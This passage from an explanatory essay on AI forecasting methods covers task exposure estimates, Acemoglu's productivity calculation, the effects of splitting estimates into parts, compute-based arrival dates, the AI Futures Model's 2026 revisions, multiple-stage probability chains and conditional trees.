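This weakest-link rule is so strict that most adults would fail it. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, but it must still be far below half. A system could easily be more capable overall than a typical adult and still fail because of one weak ability. The strictness makes more sense for machines, whose weaknesses can be far more extreme than a healthy adult's.

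Forecasters can't use this target yet. Burnell and colleagues publish only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests are lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. A simpler compromise is to require most of the parts. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success on any eight as strong evidence of generality.

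### From occupations to tasks

Predicting how AI will affect employment requires connecting its abilities to work, and economists usually do this by splitting occupations into tasks. Most use O*NET, a US government database of the activities in hundreds of occupations. They rate how well AI could do or speed up each task, then average the ratings to get an "exposure" score for the occupation.

The best-known early study, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, rated whole occupations. They labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to extend the labels to 702, using O*NET data on requirements such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and colleagues redid the analysis with data on the tasks that individual workers do, and the US figure fell to 9%. People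 with the same job title do different things, and many of them spend time on work that is hard to automate.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated individual work tasks by their exposure to language models. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, even if AI could not do the task alone. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this definition. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

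Exposure scores also depend on how finely someone divides the work. A building inspector might spend 10 hours a week visiting sites and 30 hours writing reports, with AI able to help only with the reports. If a task list counts these as two tasks, half are exposed. If it splits report writing into five tasks, five out of six are exposed, or 83%. Weighting the tasks by working time gives 75% either way, so a forecast about "half of all tasks" should include a rule for weighting them.

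A high score doesn't show whether employment will fall. If AI writes the reports instantly, each inspector can visit four times as many sites. Three-quarters of inspectors would lose their jobs if demand stayed the same, but none would if cheaper inspections led people to order four times as many. The employment data in the literature review by Karger and colleagues are mixed. One study found that the mix of occupations, sorted by exposure, was broadly stable. Another found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

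The ratings also go out of date. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) object in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that ratings of what AI can do are tied to the current generation of models. Measures of how people use AI have the same limitation. The researchers suggest asking workers what abilities their tasks require, which changes much more slowly, and measuring AI systems separately on the same abilities.

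Their method uses 18 abilities, including kinds of memory, planning and communication. A language model rates how much of each ability existing test questions demand, from 0 to 5. The researchers then estimate the level at which an AI system starts to fail. Similarly, knowing that a high jumper can clear two meters but not three is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her past jumps. Finally, employees rate how important each ability is to their work, and the researchers use those ratings as weights to calculate how well the system suits that work.

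Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and surveyed 410 employees in six fields. The systems' performance varied more between abilities than between model families, so a company that finds its AI too weak at one part of a job may gain little by changing suppliers. The researchers can profile a new model without surveying the employees again, which makes the method attractive for forecasting.

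But the final score is another weighted average, so it accounts for how important each ability is but not for whether the system has enough of each to do the job. A system that communicates very well but is very poor at an ability the job requires could still get a respectable score. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to try out, and do not treat them as predictions that the trial will succeed.

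### Acemoglu's sum

Daron Acemoglu turned task ratings into a forecast for the whole economy. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves 0.1%. For small changes, adding up these savings gives the gain in total factor productivity:

share of tasks affected × average cost saving = productivity gain.

The inputs for his ten-year forecast are 4.6% and about 15.4%, which multiply to 0.71%, or 0.07% a year.

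Each input is the product of two estimates. Acemoglu starts from Eloundou's ratings, which imply that about 20% of US work, weighted by economic importance, is exposed to AI. He assumes that AI will be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, which gives the 4.6%. Experiments with early language models suggested average savings of about 27% in labor costs. Labor is a little over half of the tasks' cost, so the overall saving is about 15.4%.

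The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.71% | 0.07% |
| AI is profitable for all exposed work | 3.1% | 0.30% |
| Exposed work doubles, to 40% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Labor savings double, to 54% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| All three changes together | 12.3% | 1.2% |

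The profitable share of exposed work has the largest effect in the table only because the table raises it more than fourfold, to its maximum, while doubling the next two inputs. It is also one of the inputs with weaker evidence, because Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to pay for a custom system before it can automate anything. A company can often apply a general language model to a new task for far less.

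Later estimates are mostly higher. Karger and colleagues report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also used Eloundou's ratings, arrived at gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Their highest figure is more than 18 times Acemoglu's because the economists made different assumptions about adoption and profitability, so rating thousands of tasks does little to narrow the range of estimates. Filippucci, Gal and Schief found gains of 0.25 to 0.6 points, using a model in which industries that make little use of AI limit the total gain.

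The calculation is still useful because it shows which input is responsible for a large or small result. Someone who expects AI to add one percentage point a year to productivity growth must either believe inputs close to those in the last row of the table or think the formula leaves out something important. It does leave out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of invention. Aghion and Bunel think the gains will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

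### When the parts don't add up

Even perfectly accurate ratings of each task would not show how well AI can do a whole job. Suppose a project has ten steps, AI completes each one correctly 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the project succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the project to succeed 95% of the time, AI would have to complete each step correctly about 99.5% of the time.

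The 60% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the same misunderstanding causes every error, the errors all occur in the same projects, and the success rate is 95%. If no project contains two errors, the rate is 50%. Testing each step separately can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to test the whole project as well. If errors are independent, a reviewer who catches and fixes half of them at each step raises the success rate from 60% to 78%.

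Steps that AI can't do at all are weak links, which limit output however good AI becomes at the other steps. Because of site visits, AI can at most quadruple the building inspector's output. If AI only halves the writing time, which is enough to count as exposure, output rises by 60%.

The size of the remaining part therefore matters more as AI improves. If people still have to do 10% of the original work, output per person can rise at most tenfold, and if they have to do 1%, at most a hundredfold. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks raises the limit by a factor of ten, as much as going from zero to 90%, though it may look like a small step on a graph of exposure. Acemoglu's sum does not capture this effect because it adds up small savings.

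Bottlenecks aren't necessarily permanent, either, because the task list only describes how people organize the work now, and employers can reorganize it. If property owners filmed their own buildings, for instance, many site visits might become unnecessary even though no AI system had learned to do them. A forecast based on today's task list would then predict automation too late.

### All tasks or all occupations

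Experts' forecasts also depend on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the dates for all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116) were 69 years apart. Both questions asked about feasibility, not deployment. In the 2016 round of the survey, the median answers were 45 years for tasks and 120 years for jobs. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the two questions in that round as logically equivalent.

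The gap has persisted despite a large change in opinion. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The expected wait fell by a little over a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations, so people asked about occupations still expected to wait almost four times as long.

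Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. They used these thresholds instead of words like "AGI" and "transformative". The median answers from the 164 people who completed the survey were 10, 25 and 50 years.

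These respondents thought going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. They also expected a longer wait for 99% of tasks than the 2016 respondents had expected for all tasks, even though the 2016 question required machines to be better and cheaper than people. The two surveys reached different people, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that people overlook the most difficult tasks when asked about "every task" and think of them when asked about the last few percent or whole occupations.

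In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey. LEAP's smaller panel has since answered a question about occupations that excludes jobs that are mainly physical and allows AI to fail at 10% of the tasks in each occupation. The panel's median answer, assuming AGI arrives this century, was 2050, which is much closer to the 2023 survey's date for tasks than to its date for occupations. A new survey could test how much the choice between tasks and occupations affects forecasts by asking the same people when AI will be able to do 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% of tasks, weighted by working time, and then when the last occupation will become automatable. Anyone whose answers conflicted could revise them before the researchers calculated a median.

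## Breaking a forecast into quantities that can be estimated

Forecasters can also split the number they want to predict, rather than the technology, into parts. For example, the year in which AI reaches some level of ability depends on how much more computing power that level requires and how fast developers' computing power grows. Each of these may be easier to estimate than the year. Researchers have tested whether splitting an estimate makes it more accurate, but they used much simpler quantities than the arrival date of AGI.

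### Experiments on splitting an estimate

For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and asked them about ten quantities. They randomly assigned each person either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate several parts that multiply to give it. They scored answers by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10.

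| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
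| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the estimate into parts reduced the error for five of the six largest quantities, but the reduction was statistically clear for only three. MacGregor and Armstrong report a typical improvement of about 20-fold on these six, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

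For three of the four smaller quantities, splitting made the estimates worse. People who guessed the number of Argentine immigrants directly were off by a factor of 5, while those who split the question into parts were off by a factor of 47. One of the parts was the population of the United States, so the split turned a question about a few thousand people into one involving hundreds of millions. People also disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the answer.

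MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed two earlier studies and found a similar pattern. For six large and uncertain quantities in one study, splitting the estimate into parts cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3. For five smaller quantities, such as the number of physicians, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation is that people have little feel for very large numbers. Armstrong's 1975 paper misprinted an answer of 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure without question.

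Splitting an estimate into parts did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who split the estimate expected 33%, but 9% were.

The people in these experiments received formulas that were correct by definition, so the results may not fully carry over to forecasts of when AI will arrive. Those forecasts seem suited to splitting because they are uncertain and depend on enormous numbers. However, a formula for AI's arrival is a theory about what causes progress, and it can give the wrong date even if every input is right.

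### How errors combine

When forecasters multiply their estimates, the errors multiply too. If two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

Logarithms make this easier to calculate, because they turn multiplication into addition. For independent factors *X*₁ to *X*ₙ with product *Y*, the variances of the logarithms add:

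Var(ln *Y*) = Var(ln *X*₁) + … + Var(ln *X*ₙ).

Suppose a forecast multiplies four quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that its logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 2. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the true value of each quantity has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and twice its estimate. If the errors are also independent, the logarithm of the product has a variance of 4(ln 2)² and a standard deviation of 2 ln 2, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 4.

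If the four errors always go in the same direction by the same proportion, the standard deviations add instead. The total is 4 ln 2, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 16. In general, when every pair of errors has the same correlation *ρ* and every logarithm has the same standard deviation *σ*, the standard deviation of ln *Y* is

*σ*√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the product of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of about 9. Someone whose direct guess would be uncertain by a factor of 10 should therefore split the estimate if the correlation is below roughly 0.6, and guess directly if it is higher.

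Correlated errors are a danger in AI forecasting. A person who is too optimistic about AI will probably overestimate how fast computing power will grow and underestimate how much of it AI needs, and both errors make the forecast date too early. Having different experts estimate different quantities may help, as long as they don't all share the same outlook.

### From computing power to a date

The usual formula for an arrival date uses effective computing power. This is the computing power that developers use to train a system, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing power, effective computing power doubles. Forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

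years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year.

The yearly gain in effective computing power, measured in orders of magnitude, is the sum of three growth rates. Using illustrative numbers, higher spending adds 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, better chip price-performance (computing power per dollar) adds 0.15, and better algorithms add 0.25. The total is 0.7, so effective computing power grows about fivefold every year. If the target needs a million times the effective computing power that today's best system used, the gap is 6 orders of magnitude, which would take about 8.6 years to close at that rate.

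| Change to the example | Years until arrival |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 |
| The target needs 1,000 times more (a gap of 9) | 12.9 |
| Growth is 10% slower throughout | 9.5 |
| Spending stops growing after four years | 12.0 |

A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 4.3 years, because growth is exponential. The best argument for the method is that it can give a useful date even when the requirement is very uncertain. But the requirement could easily be a thousand times higher or lower than estimated, which gives a range of 4.3 to 12.9 years that better data on chip prices would barely narrow.

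The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. This is the main weakness of a revenue projection in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion, which would be most of the world economy, requires another 3.7 orders of magnitude of growth. At 0.61 orders of magnitude a year, that takes six years, until about the end of 2031. The forecasters give this projection some weight but admit that there is something silly about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually leveled off.

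### Requirements based on the brain

For decades, forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, started from the number of operations the brain performs per second and projected when computers would match it. In 1988, Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil predicted 2029, and Legg gave even odds of it arriving by 2028.

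Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She also forecast how much algorithms would improve and converted that improvement into an equivalent increase in computing power. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

Some inputs to a forecast like this can be measured. Spending and chip prices are recorded, and researchers can estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much computing power old and new methods need for the same result. The computing power needed for training was a guess, because nobody has ever trained a system equivalent to a brain.

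Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the brain-based requirement but added feedback, because AI can help with AI research before it can do all of it. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much effective computing power separates AI that can do 20% of them from AI that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, more work goes into research. The model converts this work into better software using a formula from economics in which each improvement takes more effort than the last.

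Feedback shortens the last part of the wait. In the illustrative example, if AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress once the gap has shrunk from 6 orders of magnitude to 2, total growth rises from 0.7 to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the whole wait falls from 8.6 years to 7.4. Davidson's model was more realistic than Cotra's, but it relied on more guesses because nobody had measured when this speedup would begin or how large it would be.

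With Davidson's original inputs, the model put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's median with the newer data is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings. Errors in the measurable inputs to Davidson's model thus moved the date by about a decade. The new data corrected those errors but did not test the brain-based requirement.

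### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own forecasting model in December 2025. Its forecasters think test results are now a better guide than the brain to how much computing power AI needs. They also avoid the term AGI and forecast a series of more precise milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
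| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all of a company's AI software research, with judgment as good as its best researcher's |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

The original version extended METR's time horizon trend to the level that the forecasters thought an Automated Coder would need, then adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with research. The forecasters run the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges they choose, and the spread of the results becomes the forecast. Data supports only some of the inputs. The forecasters say the rest are intuitive guesses, and readers can change them on the model's website.

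Three inputs have a large effect on the forecast for the first milestone: the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, how fast the horizon is doubling now, and whether later doublings take less time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises two of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lowered his estimate of the required horizon (at 80% success) from three years to one and his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

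A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate, and only 27 months if each doubling also takes 10% less time than the one before.

The forecasters have a theoretical reason to expect faster doublings. They think AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. But this doesn't show when the speedup will start. Kokotajlo saw signs of acceleration in 2025 but leaned toward the explanation that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning and could not keep expanding it at that pace.

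The next stage depends mainly on what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still needs computing power to run them, so choosing them well matters more. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI's research taste matches that of the best human.

After that, AI might improve itself faster and faster, in what is called an intelligence explosion. This depends on whether AI's research taste improves quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. With the model's median inputs, it does not. If only research taste improved, each doubling of the speedup from AI would take 20% longer than the last, so five doublings would take 7.4 times as long as the first. In the project's earlier model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last,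 so five would take 2.8 times as long as the first. Doublings got faster in 38% of the new model's runs. In practice, growing computing power also helps, so superintelligence can still arrive when research taste alone would not be enough.

### The revisions of 2026

The forecasters adjust the model's output with their own judgment. The table shows the resulting median dates from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for the Automated Coder.

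| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians don't show how much more certain Kokotajlo was than Lifland. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's 80% range in August as January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070. The forecasters also assumed in August that AI would advance as fast as technically possible. They had not been clear about this assumption before, so it may account for some of the change since April.

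In August, the forecasters also added two alternatives to the time horizon. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1. If uplift is now *U*, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *A*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *T* months, the wait in months is

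*T* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. These give a wait of 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
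| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon but harder to measure. METR thought its study underestimated uplift, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may have overestimated how much AI helped them. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is the median answer of 30 heavy users and the second is an average from a later survey.

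Growth rates are especially sensitive to errors when uplift starts close to 1. If employees had overstated their uplift by 20% both times, the true figures would be about 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus 1 would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold. Overstating uplift by the same percentage each time would therefore make its growth look slower than it was.

By autumn, the staff's answers were far higher. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If the same figure applied to coding, the Automated Coder would be four months away under Kokotajlo's formula. But these answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress by much less.

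In August, forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project took as a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasts' errors were independent. Averaging three estimates that are each uncertain by two years reduces the uncertainty to about 1.2 years if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are fully correlated. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs.

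METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which surprised the forecasters. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

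They responded partly by keeping only the model runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Selecting the runs that match new evidence is reasonable if the model is basically right and only its inputs were uncertain. But such a large surprise suggests that part of the model's structure is wrong, so the selected runs may match the present for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the surprise and reached no strong conclusions. The simpler extrapolations therefore deserve at least as much weight as the February date.

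The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were between 1.3 and 3. If AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6. Outsiders cannot narrow this range without the evidence Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said of the speedup that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

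Other forecasters moved less. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He thinks people who changed their dates sharply because of METR's report should have done so months earlier. The gap Naam found between time horizons and real research tasks is another reason to be cautious about any date based on time horizons.

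### When one guess determines the date

The main objection to models like this is that one input nobody can measure may determine the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time in a December 2025 test and left his other inputs unchanged, the date moved five years later, to 2034.

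METR's simpler model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to understand and gives it fewer ways to fit noise in the data. It still relies on guesses, and leaving out a parameter can hide one. A model without a parameter for faster doublings assumes that doublings don't speed up, which is no better supported than assuming they do. METR's researcher accepts that a complicated world may need a complicated model, and mainly objects to how strongly the forecast date depends on the parameter for faster doublings.

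The modelers can reply that the guess is at least visible. Someone who just says "2032" may rely on the same assumption about time horizons, but nobody can see it or test what happens without it. Two people who disagree about the AI Futures Model can find the input they disagree on and argue about that. In the August revision, for example, the forecasters added methods that depend less on whether doublings would speed up, because they knew people disagreed strongly about it.

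But a list of parameters includes only the guesses that modelers know they are making. The project's earlier model, published with its *AI 2027* scenario, contained an unnoticed assumption that software improvements would not become harder to find, and an error in how it estimated AI's help with research. When the forecasters fixed these problems, modeled the computing power needed for experiments and updated their other inputs, their forecast for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. They say improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

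A date from such a model should therefore come with a range of values for the model's most influential inputs and with dates from models with different structures. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* still supports using the model for planning, and compares it to a military wargame, which can leave planners better prepared even though it can't predict a war precisely. The response recommends plans that would work if AGI came soon, and warns against actions that would do serious damage if the forecast were badly wrong.

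## Breaking a forecast into linked questions

Forecasters who don't want to rely on a model with dozens of parameters can instead list events that must happen before the outcome, or that would make it more or less likely, and estimate a probability for each. Each event becomes a yes-or-no question, and some of these questions can resolve decades before the outcome does.

### Chains of necessary steps

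In the simplest version, every event is a necessary step. Suppose an outcome takes ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The outcome then has a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰). If each step instead has an 80% chance, the outcome has an 11% chance. A moderate disagreement about every step therefore becomes a large disagreement about the outcome.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used such a chain in 2023 to argue that transformative AGI is less than 1% likely by 2043. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so a superhuman system too expensive for ordinary work would not count. Each estimate in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

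| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
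| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

No single estimate accounts for the low total. If AI were certain to become cheap enough, the total would rise only to 2.5%, and if nothing could derail progress, it would rise only to 1.1%. To reach 50%, a critic would have to raise the typical step's probability from 58% to 93%, which means disagreeing with nearly all of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates.

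Critics call this kind of argument the "multiple-stage fallacy," a name from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of their complaints is that the steps share causes. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to turn out easy, giving each of ten steps a 90% chance, or hard, giving each a 30% chance. Each step considered alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying the ten together gives 0.6%. The true probability is about 17%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A forecaster who accounted for this would give the first step 60% and, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, the second 75%, the third 84% and the last almost 90%.

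Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their estimates are conditional on the earlier steps. If so, the multiplication is correct, but conditional estimates are hard to make. To judge whether chip production will grow enough, for example, a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has AI that can do almost any job, takes less time to train than a person, and costs less to employ. Investors in that world would have very strong reasons to build chip factories. Their estimate of 46% for this step seems low for such a world, and a forecaster can easily slip into answering for today's world instead.

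A chain also leaves out alternative routes. For instance, AI might never learn faster than people, but a company could train one system slowly and then copy it a million times. If half the failures at each 60% step can be worked around, each step has an 80% chance, and the probability of completing a ten-step chain rises from 0.6% to 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's demanding definition rules out some of these routes, since AI that does only office work would not meet it, however it was built.

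The remaining complaint is that people avoid very high probabilities. If ten steps each have a 95% chance and a cautious forecaster says 80% for each, the combined forecast will be 11% when it should be 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did give three of their steps 90% or 95%, and they argued that getting the total above 10% would take probabilities that seem unreasonably high. Readers can test that claim by entering their own probabilities in the table.

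Multiplying the probabilities of linked steps can support opposite conclusions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people who disagreed about the danger from AI for the best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the worried group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If each side multiplied ten steps at 60% each, extinction and survival would both come out at 0.6%, although the two must add up to 100%. Forecasters who use a chain should therefore build another for the opposite outcome, and look for missing routes if the totals don't add up to 100%.

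Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that project disagreed about who should have to make the longer argument. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past need several steps of theory to explain it, while their opponents can just point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

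### Choosing questions by how much they would teach

A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome, which forecasters call the ultimate question, and adds nearer events that would change its probability. These events don't all have to be necessary for the outcome. For each one, the forecaster estimates how likely it is and how likely the outcome would be if it happened. Forecasters hope to find near-term questions whose answers would greatly change their estimate of the distant outcome.

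Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome *U* a 10% chance and an indicator *C* a 30% chance. She would raise the outcome to 20% if the indicator occurred. Her probability if it does not occur follows from the other three numbers:

(0.10 − 0.30 × 0.20)/0.70 = 5.7%.

The numbers also limit each other. Since the indicator has a 30% chance of occurring, she cannot say that the outcome would be more than 33% likely if the indicator occurred. Otherwise, the chance of both happening would be higher than the chance of the outcome happening at all.

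She can measure how much she expects to learn by the expected reduction in variance. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 10%. Depending on the answer to the indicator question, the variance will become 0.16 or 0.054. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.0857, so learning the answer reduces the variance by about 4.8% on average.

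The Forecasting Research Institute uses logarithms instead. Its formula for the value of information is

*P*(*C*) × *D*(*P*(*U*|*C*), *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *C*) × *D*(*P*(*U*|not *C*), *P*(*U*)),

where *P*(*U*|*C*) is the probability of the outcome if the indicator occurs, and

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. With logarithms to base 10, the example gives 0.0094. The most that anyone could learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself, which is worth

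−*P*(*U*) log *P*(*U*) − (1 − *P*(*U*)) log(1 − *P*(*U*)),

or 0.141 in this case. The indicator is thus worth 6.7% of the maximum. The percentage is the same whatever the base of the logarithm.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The second change is 900 times as large when measured by squared distance. Logarithms reduce that ratio to about nine, and dividing by each forecaster's maximum makes the smaller change count for more than the larger one. The percentage is a good measure of how much someone has learned in proportion to what they didn't know, but not of how much the answer should affect a decision, because few plans depend on whether a risk is 0.1% or 0.2%.

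### The conditional trees study

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested the method between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

Each interviewee gave a probability for this, then named events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best event, said how much it would change the forecast, and repeated the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered interviewees $1,000 for one of the most valuable questions, but they still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events.

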